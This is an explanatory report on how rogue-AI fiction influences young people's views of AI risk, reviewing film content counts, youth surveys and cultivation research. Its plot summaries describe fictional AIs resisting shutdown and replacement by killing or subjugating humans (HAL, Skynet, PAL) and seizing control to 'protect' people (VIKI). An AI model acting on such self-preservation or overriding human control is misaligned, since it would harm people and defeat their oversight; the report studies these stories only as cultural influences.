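# How dystopian AI fiction shapes young people's perceptions of AI risk

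## What do rogue-AI stories show, and how can their influence be measured?

In dystopian AI fiction, artificial intelligence (AI) brings about a bad future. The best-known kind is the rogue-AI story, in which an AI system escapes or resists human control and harms people. The plot predates the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and exterminate humanity. Film, television, games and novels have retold this plot since, and many children (up to 12), adolescents (13 to 17) and young adults (18 to 25) encountered it before they used an AI system.

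These stories reach most people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Whether the films also change minds is a question about risk perception, which covers how likely, how bad and how near a person judges a danger to be, and how much it worries them.

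### The plot and its neighbours

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. When HAL learns that the astronauts mean to disconnect it, it kills all but one of them. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war against humanity because people might shut it down, and sends machines to hunt the survivors. VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), is trying to protect people, but it concludes that the surest way to keep them safe is to take away their freedom, and it orders the household robots to enforce this.

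The same story also reaches children as comedy. In the animated family film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant named PAL learns that its inventor is about to replace it and orders an army of new home robots to round up all humans and launch them into space. A quarrelling family stops them, helped by a pug that the robots cannot classify as a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread.

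In a typical rogue-AI story, a machine that people built to serve them develops a will of its own, turns on them, and has to be fought. Its reasons for turning vary, and usually have more to do with storytelling than engineering. In *Fiction meets fact*, Endres and Frieß compare two humanoid household robots. Andrew in *Bicentennial Man* (1999) comes to want a wife and a middle-class life, while the robot in *T.I.M.* (2023) becomes manipulative, obsessive and aggressive. They attribute the difference to the needs of each plot, not to technical design. Someone who watched both films would learn how a frightening robot behaves, but very little about what makes a robot go wrong.

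Many dystopian AI stories have no uprising. In "Hated in the Nation", a 2016 episode of the series *Black Mirror*, a government secretly uses robotic bees for surveillance, and a human hacker turns them into murder weapons. *Her* (2013) explores dependence through a lonely man who falls in love with an operating system that eventually leaves him. Job loss has also become a subject. TheWrap's *TV Writers Worry AI Will Replace Them* (2026) describes television writers putting fears about their own jobs into their scripts.

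Other films feature friendly robots, such as Baymax, the inflatable nurse in *Big Hero 6* (2014). Many films fit more than one category. In *WALL-E* (2008), the hero is a gentle rubbish-collecting robot, the villain is an autopilot that refuses to take the humans' ship home, and the humans have grown so used to being waited on that they barely walk.

### How often is AI the villain?

Journalists tend to present AI in film as usually the villain. DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) starts from that premise, and RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* describes AIs breaking through their programming as "the most familiar trope in AI film". Content analysis, in which researchers sort a set of works into fixed categories and count them, gives a more balanced picture.

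Hammele's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film* sorted 71 Western feature films from 1970 to 2020 by plot structure. According to *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024), AI endangers a whole society, as Skynet does, in 15 of the films and particular individuals in 14. These threat plots form the largest group, at about 40% of the films, but only about one film in five involves danger to society at large. In another 21 films the AI is in danger from humans who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it, and 20 deal with love, parenthood or friendship between a human and an AI. The threat came mostly from toughness and physical strength in films from the 1970s to the 1990s, and from cunning, manipulation and networks in those from the 2010s. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a program with no body, fits the later pattern.

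*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data-journalism newsletter Stat Significant, offers a much larger and rougher count, using a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. It found AI characters in nearly 15% of mainstream films of the 2020s. AI characters are villains about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years.

Other studies count something other than films, which is one reason their figures differ. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, ran text-analysis software over the synopses of 113 films. The largest cluster, 27% of the text that the software could classify, described humans fighting hostile machines. The next largest, at 22%, described AI helping humans in battle. Because these percentages are shares of words, franchises with long, violent synopses count for more. *Terminator* films dominate the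 first cluster and *Star Wars* films the second.

Fiction looks even friendlier when researchers count robots. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues catalogued 108 robots from 134 mostly English-language films and found that 49 of the 59 servants and assistants among them stayed loyal to their owners. Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and found the portrayals polarised between extreme sociability and violence, with sociability slightly ahead.

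Only one of these analyses concerns films for the young. In *Diferencias intergeneracionales en el imaginario cultural de la IA asociadas al relato*, Freire-Sánchez, López-González and Rodríguez López-Ros analysed the 20 animated films with AI characters that had the highest IMDb ratings in July 2023, all aimed at viewers aged 6 to 18. The typical robot is a friend, a mentor or a hero. Nine of the films contain some kind of machine rebellion, but it mostly consists of robots departing from the established order, with no war on humans. The researchers conclude from this that Generation Z does not picture AI as a danger. Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because they questioned no young people and their sample includes *Inside Out*, whose characters are the emotions in a girl's head rather than AIs.

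None of the counts weights titles by audience size or includes games or novels. They do show that a child who grows up on popular film will meet kind machines as well as murderous ones, and probably the kind ones first.

### Eight stories about AI, and four things a story might change

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), published three years before ChatGPT's release, reports a still-useful survey of how people respond to common stories about AI. The survey presented eight narratives common in English-language culture, four hopes and four matching fears, to a weighted sample of 1,078 people in the UK. The youngest age band was 16 to 34. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they knew each narrative, how they felt about it on a scale from concerned to excited, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

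| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Take over everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
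| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Enable computers to become more powerful than humans | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The Uprising row is the closest to a rogue-AI story, but the statement respondents read is milder than the films. It mentions greater power but not rebellion or harm, so the 30% who thought it likely were not all expecting a violent rebellion like Skynet's. Age made little difference to whether people expected to feel its effects in their lifetime, with 20% of those aged 16 to 34 expecting this, compared with 21% of those over 55.

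The table also shows why "does fiction make people afraid of AI?" is several questions at once. A story might change four separate things.

Factual beliefs are the simplest place to look for fiction's influence. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues consider less accurate than describing computers that think or learn. Fiction is a likely source of this idea, since most AI on screen has a body; 74 of the 108 robots in the catalogue by Saffari and colleagues are humanoid. Only 14 respondents mentioned a work of fiction, but this is weak evidence either way, because respondents were asked what AI is, not where they got the idea.

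People's concern about an AI outcome can differ from how likely they think it is. Half of the respondents were concerned about people preferring AI to human company, but only 18% thought it likely. More respondents thought smarter weapons were likely (42%) than were concerned about them (34%). A film could easily make a disaster more upsetting without making it seem more probable, and a study that measured only fear couldn't distinguish these effects.

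The fourth is support for policies, which does not follow from the other three. Someone frightened by a film might want a ban or stricter testing, or might decide that nothing can be done. The UK survey did not cover particular policies, but 62% of its respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops.

### Telling influence from coincidence

The easiest way to look for an effect is to ask people what they watch and what they think, and see whether the answers are related. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (one rises in exact proportion as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). Much of the research on cultivation, the idea that long exposure to repeated media messages gradually moves beliefs towards what the media show, relies on such correlations.

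*Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,008 people representing Poland's population as a whole rather than young people specifically. About 30% said they learned about AI from science fiction films and series. Of that group, 24% had a negative attitude to AI, compared with 33% of the full sample, which implies roughly 37% among everyone else. The report suggests that films help to "tame" the new technology.

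Learning about AI from films may make people view it more favourably. But the share who learned about AI from films rose with education, and so did favourable attitudes to AI. Education could be producing both, in which case the films would have no effect. Or people who already like technology may choose science fiction. Similarly, if a survey finds that heavy viewers are more afraid, anxious people may be seeking out frightening stories, or something else, such as age or family background, may explain both the viewing and the fear. Researchers can adjust only for the rival causes they measured.

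The size of a correlation matters as much as its direction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%, and one of 0.3 for 9%. The gap in the Polish figures, 24% against 37%, corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.12, or about 1.5% of the variation in who is negative about AI. Small correlations can still matter across millions of people. If half of a population watches a lot of science fiction and half of it is fearful, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55 in every 100 heavy viewers are fearful, against 45 in every 100 light viewers. Such small correlations are also hard to detect. A study needs nearly 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, so finding no correlation in a survey of 100 students does not show that none exists.

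A randomised experiment can establish cause. The researcher randomly assigns people to watch either a rogue-AI film or something else, then compares the two groups. Random assignment roughly balances education, temperament and earlier fears between the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the film. Experimenters often express the result in standard deviations, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average. With two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

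Most experiments test only one story and measure responses within minutes, when viewers may still be experiencing narrative transportation, the absorption of attention, feeling and imagery in a story. The comparison group has almost certainly seen *The Terminator* or something like it, so the experiment measures the effect of one more film and reveals little about the effect of watching such films throughout childhood. The choice of comparison film also matters, since any tense thriller may leave viewers jumpy, whether or not it involves AI. Results from university students may not apply to nine-year-olds, who may find different films frightening, and for different reasons.

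Interviews can reveal details that a questionnaire would miss, such as a young woman mentioning Skynet as a joke or a teenager using an episode of *Black Mirror* to explain why he distrusts a particular app. They cannot establish what caused a belief or how common it is. People also do not reliably know where their beliefs came from, and an interviewee who credits a film with an opinion may have held that opinion before seeing it.

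## What do young people believe about the dangers of AI, and where do they learn it?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, young people worry mostly about things AI is already doing: faking pictures, thinking for them at school and threatening the jobs they hope to get. Few bring up an AI takeover on their own, though many say it concerns them when a pollster mentions it.

### Naming a danger and recognising one

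*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 US adolescents aged 13 to 17 by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of these, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 26% a negative one, and 34% equal amounts of both. They were more hopeful about their own lives, which only 15% expected AI to affect badly. Pew also put an open question to adolescents, and their answers are the best guide to what comes to mind first.

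Pew then asked the 354 adolescents who expected harm to society to give their main reason in their own words. In the coded answers, 34% wrote about relying too much on AI or losing critical thinking and creativity, 25% about lost jobs, 13% about misinformation, 6% about the environment and 5% about harm to students or schooling (Pew Research Center, 2026). A further 6% expected people to misuse AI, and 7% wrote that AI is a threat. That last category would include fear of a takeover as well as vaguer alarm. Only about a quarter of adolescents got the question, so the 7% represents just under 2% of all US adolescents.

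One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans". She imagines a human villain, more like the hacker in "Hated in the Nation" than Skynet.

The true share of adolescents who fear an AI takeover is probably higher than 2%. Pew did not ask those who expected AI to do equal good and harm what harm they had in mind, and asking people for their main reason can miss their other reasons.

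Loss of control ranked much higher in a 2024 poll. YouGov surveyed 1,017 US teenagers aged 13 to 18 for the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, and TIME reported the results. Some 80% said it was extremely or somewhat important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, about the same share as for social inequality (78%) and climate change (77%). When asked about specific risks, 59% were concerned about misinformation, 58% about deepfakes (AI-made fakes of people's faces or voices), and 47% about advanced AI escaping human control.

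The gap between 47% and 2% probably comes from how the question was asked. A teenager only has to find a danger plausible and bad to agree that it is concerning, but has to be thinking about it already to name it unprompted. Anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film will recognise this danger when asked about it. A rogue-AI story could leave someone with a fear they mention only when asked, so both figures could be about right. The newer polls below give no comparable figure for loss of control, so it is unclear whether the 47% has risen since 2024.

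### Fakes, false accusations and jobs

*Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), from the UK Safer Internet Centre, covers the widest range of worries. In November 2025 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 and asked about each worry separately.

| Worry | Share worried |
|---|---|
| Not being able to tell whether something is real or made by AI | 60% |
| Someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them | 60% |
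| Their school thinking they used AI for their work when they didn't | 53% |
| AI changing what jobs they can do as adults | 52% |
| People their age getting really close to AI, as if to a friend | 45% |
| People their age using AI to do their schoolwork for them | 39% |
| AI being bad for the environment | 40% (ages 8–12), 35% (ages 13–17) |

Young people's own experience can explain some of these worries without any influence from film. Among children aged 8 to 12, 14% had seen people their age use AI to make rude or inappropriate pictures or videos of others, and 12% of adolescents had seen people their age make sexual ones.

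Young people see a lot of cheating with AI but don't rank it high as a danger. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 59% of US adolescents thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. But in the UK, more respondents worried about being falsely accused of cheating than about classmates who actually cheat.

Only about a fifth of each age group agreed that AI is bad for the environment, although well over a third worried that it might be. Respondents to the survey by Cave and colleagues were also more likely to worry about an outcome than to expect it, and the same may be true of the 47% in the 2024 poll.

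*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes a later UK poll, which Survation ran for the BBC from 2 to 17 July 2026 with 2,087 teenagers aged 13 to 18. Only 28% were worried about AI, and 66% were not. Of the worried group, 46% named the effect on jobs as a main concern and 45% the effect on human creativity, or about 13% of all the teenagers in each case. In the Opinium survey eight months earlier, 52% worried about jobs, but the two polls are not directly comparable. Survation reports particular concerns only for those who had already said they were worried about AI in general, whereas Opinium reports each worry for everyone. The lower figure therefore does not show that concern collapsed. Even so, 39% of the teenagers in the Survation poll thought AI tools should be off limits to under-16s.

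*Generative AI in Uncertain Times* (Powers-O'Brien and Rochman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 US users of generative AI aged 15 to 18, conducted in July and August 2025 for the Family Online Safety Institute with support from TikTok and a games industry association. When asked to choose their biggest concern about generative AI from a list, respondents most often chose the loss of critical thinking (19%), followed by the impact on future generations (15%). Only 7% said they had no concerns. Girls chose critical thinking almost twice as often as boys (25% against 13%), while boys were more likely to choose the job market (16% against 9%).

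The share of teenagers with some concern about AI is either 28% or 93%, depending on who is asked and how. When a question presumes that respondents have a biggest concern, they tend to name one. Neither figure is good evidence of how often teenagers worry about AI, or of whether their generation is frightened or carefree.

Outside Britain and the United States, the largest source is EU Kids Online (2026), a research network that surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries. It asked whether they worried about "fake pictures and untrue stories" made with new technologies and the problems these might cause. Overall, 36% agreed and 41% disagreed, but agreement ranged from 19% in Switzerland to 58% in Spain. In Estonia, Finland, Norway and Poland, the network also asked 2,234 recent users of generative AI how it would affect their lives over the next ten years. Only 6% expected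 a mostly negative effect. The most common answer was "I don't know", which 43% chose overall, including two-thirds of those in Poland.

In the network's interviews with 244 adolescents aged 13 to 17, many feared that AI would make people lazy or less able, including future doctors and lawyers. Several worried about work, and Erik, a 16-year-old in Estonia, had chosen a career that he thought AI could not take over. Fewer mentioned the environment or bias. Gonzalo, 17, from Spain, thought AI could start a third world war if Vladimir Putin believed a convincing fake of Donald Trump insulting him. In the Terminator films, by contrast, the AI Skynet starts the war itself.

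When UNICEF researchers consulted 10- to 17-year-olds in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States about their interests online, participants brought up AI without being asked about it. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) describes their concerns about sexual and deceptive fakes, stolen data, dependence and wrong answers, but none about an AI takeover. The consultations cannot show how common these concerns are, but they make it harder to dismiss the Pew result as peculiar to the United States.

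Job loss is a prominent worry among young adults. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 73% of US adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. It also reports that 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the first time Pew had found a majority in this age group. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults of all ages in the same survey were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

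Some young people think AI has already replaced workers. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes an Axios–Generation Lab survey, conducted in July and August 2026, of 1,075 US adults aged 18 to 34, an age range that extends well past young adulthood. In the survey, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% meant themselves, and Talev notes that research suggests the real share of losses is smaller than the poll implies. Fear of AI's effect on the labour market evidently coexists with using it, since 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before, and 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month.

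### How children picture AI

Polls show which dangers young people pick out, but not what they think AI is. A child who imagines AI as a metal person may tick the same box as one who imagines it as a search engine, but for different reasons.

The standard summary of research on this subject is Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues' *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (2023). They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar in December 2022 and found 591 records. They kept the 25 original studies in English that reported what learners in formal education thought about AI. From these they extracted 110 ideas, which they grouped into 42 categories and eight themes. Three experts then sorted the ideas independently and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for the categories and 0.86 for the themes (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

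Several of the studies' findings are relevant to rogue-AI stories. Five studies reported that learners gave AI human qualities or thought it imitated people, and three found a belief that AI works like the human brain. Five studies found that learners focused on particular applications, such as robotics, digital assistants or recommendation systems. Only one of the 25, Kreinsen and Schulz (2021), reported the stronger idea that AI has a body with arms, legs and feelings, which is little evidence for a belief that commentators treat as typical of children.

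Bewersdorff and colleagues describe learners' views of AI's dangers as "binary" and unspecific. Their review mostly describes people who feel both fear and hope but can't say much about either, rather than children who see AI as either wonderful or deadly. Two studies found fears that participants struggled to connect to any particular risk, and six found negative views of what AI would do to people and society. Studies of teachers and of future doctors also found a belief that AI would replace other people's jobs but not their own.

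The review is hard to use as evidence about children, mainly because only eight of its 25 studies involved school pupils. Eight involved university students, most of them in medicine, and eight involved teachers, with one study covering more than one group. The review pools all of these groups in each category, so a fear that appears in two studies may come only from teachers. The number of studies reporting an idea also doesn't show how many people hold it. Half the samples had 81 participants or fewer, and the review lists an idea whether most of them held it or only a few. The high agreement between experts shows that the categories are clear, but not how common the beliefs are.

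The review is also dated, because its search took place about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Participants in the studies it covered had formed their ideas before they could talk to anything like it. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children and adolescents aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12.

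Young people still associate AI with human-like traits despite this change, and products now encourage them to. In the survey by Powers-O'Brien and Rochman, 42% of US teenage users said that talking to generative AI feels like talking to a human, and 44% said its behaviour freaks them out. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 62% of 8-year-olds had used AI with an avatar or a human-like form, and that 31% of all 8- to 17-year-olds used a chatbot or AI companion that they thought of as a friend. An 18-year-old in its focus groups described how Snapchat presents its chatbot as a character with a customisable face.

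Most of the newer misconceptions involve too much trust in AI. Özkul and Vosloo quote a participant from Sierra Leone, aged 10 to 13, who believed that one could tell ChatGPT confidential information "and it won't tell anyone at all". Another in the same age group, from Brazil, thought ChatGPT could help with emotions as well as questions. In the survey by Common Sense Media, only 35% of respondents knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. A child who had learned about AI chiefly from Skynet would be unlikely to think it more reliable or discreet than it is. If fiction contributes to these misconceptions, the helpful robots of children's animation are a more likely source.

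Young people can also feel reassured that humans will be able to control AI. Ivan, a 15-year-old from Serbia whom EU Kids Online interviewed, thought people could switch AI off if it turned out badly: "one button and that's it". HAL and Skynet both turn on people because people try to switch them off. Ivan either has not taken in this plot or does not think it applies to real AI.

Recent surveys that offer a middle answer provide little evidence that young people hold all-or-nothing views of AI. In the Common Sense Media survey, 52% expected AI to have equally positive and negative effects on their lives in the next few years, while 14% expected mostly negative ones. Some of the 52% may have picked the middle answer because it seemed safe, but the survey would not have produced this result if young people were split into enthusiasts and doomsayers.

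### Where young people say they learned about AI

The UK Safer Internet Centre asked children aged 8 to 17 where they had learned to use AI safely. The most common answers were parents or carers (37%) and school (36%). Some had looked it up and taught themselves (22%), and others had learned from friends (20%), social media (18%) or an AI tool itself (17%), while 19% had never learned about it. Children could apparently choose several answers, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

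American surveys show that much of this education is patchy. In the Common Sense Media survey, 56% of children and adolescents said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely, and the same share said their school had. Only 51% said their school had talked to them about how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Of the older teenagers Powers-O'Brien and Rochman surveyed, 28% named themselves as the person most responsible for teaching them about generative AI.

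The absence of films from the UK answers does not show that they don't matter, because the question was about learning to use AI safely. A child whose fears of AI all came from films such as *The Terminator* could truthfully answer it without mentioning films. Asking where someone had first heard that AI might be dangerous could produce a very different list.

The sources people report also depend on the answers a survey offers. People tend to choose from the listed options, and few would think to write in a cartoon they saw at age six. In the Polish population survey by Bieńko and colleagues, science fiction was one of the recorded sources, and about 30% of respondents named it.

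Even with a well-designed survey question, it would be hard to trace a belief about AI to its source, because the same idea can reach a young person in several ways. A 13-year-old may see a clip from a robot film on TikTok, hear a friend joke about it the next day and then discuss it in class. The 13-year-old could honestly answer social media, friends or school, and the survey would miss the film where the idea began. Respondents may also attribute their distrust of AI to a film when they already felt it before watching.

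Self-reports also measure contact with a source, not whether it changed what young people believe. A pupil who has a compulsory lesson on AI safety will tick "school" even if the lesson changed none of their beliefs. To find out whether parents, lessons or films had an effect, researchers would need to know what the child believed beforehand.

### Does the robot image come from films?

Writers on AI education often assume that films lead young people to picture AI as a human-like robot. The idea is plausible, but the source they usually cite offers little evidence for it. Bewersdorff and colleagues write that this picture "might originate" in films such as *The Terminator*, citing earlier work by Cave and others. For each of the 25 studies they reviewed, they recorded participants' ideas about AI, the country, the sample size and the kind of institution, but not what participants had watched.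 Their review therefore could not have detected a link between films and the robot picture, however strong. Later writers can easily drop the cautious "might" when they repeat the claim.

The UK survey by Cave and colleagues is little help here because most respondents were adults and none were asked where their ideas came from.

The most direct evidence from young people comes from interviews by EU Kids Online. Sara, 13, from Italy, said she feared that robots might surpass humans "like you see in a lot of movies". A 17-year-old boy from Latvia said he had seen many films and series about robots trying to take over the world. Films are part of how at least these two think about AI, and both made the connection without being asked.

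In her full answer, Sara began with self-driving cars, which scared her because no human was in charge, and then moved on to robots and films. In his, the Latvian boy was discussing whether AI might replace teachers, which he found frightening and fascinating, and he ended by insisting on human contact. In both cases, the film may have caused the fear or may have supplied a comparison for a fear that came from somewhere else, and the order in which people mention things in an interview cannot show which.

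Children can also learn to associate AI with robots from sources other than fiction. Tom, 13, from Estonia, expected robots to take over everything soon, citing the Tesla robots that Elon Musk has built. He worried about jobs in shops. Some schools introduce AI through robotics, and one study in the Bewersdorff review found that learners defined AI in terms of programming and robots. Even researchers' questions can reinforce the association. EU Kids Online asked about worries over new technologies "such as Generative AI, Interactive toys, Robots", which could lead a 9-year-old to group them together.

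Researchers could properly test the influence of films by asking the same children what they had watched and how they pictured AI, then comparing those of the same age with similar experience of robot toys, voice assistants and classroom robotics. If films matter, children who watched more should describe robots more often. A randomised experiment would be better still, if it recorded children's ideas beforehand and again weeks later. Neither the review nor any of the surveys and interviews here took either approach. Films probably contribute to the robot image, but none of this work shows how much, or whether children who picture a robot are more afraid of AI.

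## Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

Some surveys of adults have found that heavy viewers of science fiction fear AI more than other people do, while others have found that they view robots more favourably or that there is no difference. None of these surveys covered children or adolescents.

Most of the research builds on cultivation theory, which began with studies of television violence and fear of crime. Critics have long disputed whether television causes that fear, and their arguments apply just as well to science fiction and fear of AI.

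### How researchers test for cultivation

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, started the Cultural Indicators project in 1967. Gerbner thought television was distinctive because it showed similar stories to a whole population every day from infancy. Most researchers studying media effects missed this, in his view, because they exposed people to a particular message and looked for a change soon afterwards. He and four colleagues describe their own method in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002).

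The method's first step was to code the characters and events in a week of television drama each year. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reports that the team had analysed 1,674 programmes by 1979. They counted only clear physical violence, in which someone hurt or killed a person or credibly threatened to. They also recorded who suffered it, and found that female characters were much more likely than male ones to be victims.

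The researchers then write survey questions that do not mention television but have a "television answer", one that fits the world on screen better than the real one. One such answer was that older people are the most likely victims of crime, which was false.

Respondents also estimate how long they watch on an average day, and the researchers divide them into light, medium and heavy viewers, keeping the groups as equal in size as possible. Three hours a day could therefore count as heavy viewing in one sample and medium in another. The researchers then compare heavy and light viewers with similar backgrounds. If 50% of the heavy viewers and 42% of the light viewers gave the television answer, the "cultivation differential" would be eight percentage points.

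Viewing figures are only viewers' own estimates, so Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, words the theory's central claim as a prediction about people who say they watch more television. Someone who forgets half of what they watched may end up in the wrong group.

By 1980 Gerbner's team had noticed that television seemed to affect people differently. Heavy viewers were less mistrustful of other people than light viewers among non-white respondents, but more mistrustful among white respondents. The team called this convergence between the two groups' heavy viewers "mainstreaming". If science fiction had the same effect, it could make AI enthusiasts warier and sceptics less wary without changing the average level of fear.

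They also described "resonance", a stronger effect on people whose own lives resemble what they see on screen. People in high-crime areas, for example, were more susceptible to television's picture of a dangerous world.

In some of this early research, Gerbner and colleagues questioned adolescent students repeatedly and found that those who watched a lot of television had become markedly more apprehensive a year later. Because the viewing came before the change, this is better evidence that television influenced them than a single survey can give. The surveys of science fiction and AI described below did not follow adolescents over time.

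### A small effect with a disputed cause

Across five decades of research, the average effect of watching television on people's beliefs has been small and very stable. In *Television, Continuity, and Change*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 separate samples. The average correlation between viewing and holding beliefs that match what television shows was 0.107, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people.

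Even this may be an overestimate. Smaller samples produced larger effects, a pattern that can arise when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. Morgan and Shanahan are also not neutral judges of the theory, since they co-wrote the 2002 chapter with Gerbner.

The same researchers later examined social media, where young people now see many of their film clips. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.123 between social media use and people's attitudes and beliefs across 66 samples. The correlation was higher in younger samples and in studies that measured exposure to specific content instead of general use. This makes it plausible that rogue-AI clips would affect young people somewhat more than adults. But the average covers many attitudes and beliefs, so it doesn't measure how such clips affect views of AI.

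Even a stable correlation does not show that television causes the beliefs. In 1979 the psychologists Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. People in dangerous areas may have had good reason both to be afraid and to stay at home watching television. Gerbner's team replied that television's effect might be strongest in high-crime areas, an idea they called resonance, and that an average across all neighbourhoods could hide it.

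The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used. In *The "Scary World" of the Nonviewer and Other Anomalies* (1980), he controlled for several personal characteristics at once, and the relationship between viewing and fear largely disappeared. He also found that fear did not rise steadily with viewing, which it should have done if television caused it. People who never watched television were more fearful than light viewers, and those who watched the most were less fearful than other heavy viewers.

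Gerbner's team answered that people at the extremes were few and unusual. They also argued that controlling for everything at once can conceal real effects that run in opposite directions in different groups, as mainstreaming predicts. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. If heavy viewers can be more fearful, less fearful or the same, almost any result will fit unless researchers predict the direction for each group in advance.

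Fear of AI could also lead people to watch more science fiction. In the chapter in Bryant and Zillmann, Gerbner's team dismiss the question of which comes first as misleading, because people are born into a world with television and have never lived without it. They also argue that most people watch whatever is on when they are free. This defence was stronger when nearly everyone watched the same few channels, and it is weak for science fiction, which people usually choose because they like it.

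### From all television to one genre

Gerbner's team were sceptical of studying genres separately. They argued that people who watch a lot of one kind of programme tend to watch a lot of everything, and that programmes that seem different share the same picture of society. The 2021 analysis by Hermann and colleagues gives this argument some support, because overall viewing had a stronger effect than viewing particular genres, although the effect of overall viewing has weakened over time.

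Total viewing time is a poor measure of how much AI people see on screen, because someone who watches five hours of football and cookery a day will see very little. Researchers interested in AI have therefore mostly studied genre-specific cultivation, asking how often people watch science fiction.

Researchers have often skipped the first step of Gerbner's method, which is to establish what is on screen before predicting how viewers' beliefs will change. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found earlier accounts suggesting that menacing AI outweighs friendly AI in science fiction, but no systematic count to confirm this. They therefore did not predict whether science fiction fans would be more or less supportive of AI.

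Existing counts of films justify this caution, because they include many loyal robots as well as killers. A viewer raised on R2-D2 and WALL-E could grow fond of robots through the same process Gerbner described. The theory may therefore still be right even if heavy viewers do not fear AI.

### What surveys have found about robots and AI

The best-known study to find more favourable attitudes among heavier viewers is about robots. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) questioned 287 people aged 19 to 73. They recruited 132 of them at a London showing of *Blade Runner*, where the audience had bought tickets without knowing which film they would see. Riek had also brought a robot that mimicked people's facial expressions. The other 155 answered online.

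Participants said which of 12 robot films they had seen and completed an 11-item scale of negative attitudes towards robots. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes and is much stronger than the average in cultivation research.

Riek and colleagues then looked at each film separately. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, which the researchers classed as positive portrayals, had slightly more favourable attitudes. Attitudes were not significantly linked to having seen any of the films classed as negative, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers did not record when people had seen the films, how often, or whether they had watched to the end.

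In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found that US adults with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after allowing for demographic differences. They analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,541 people and classed about 26% as having a heightened fear.

Respondents who feared robots and AI also tended to fear loneliness, drones and unemployment, so some of them may have been fearful in general rather than afraid of machines in particular. This would explain the link with science fiction if fearful people were also drawn to frightening stories.

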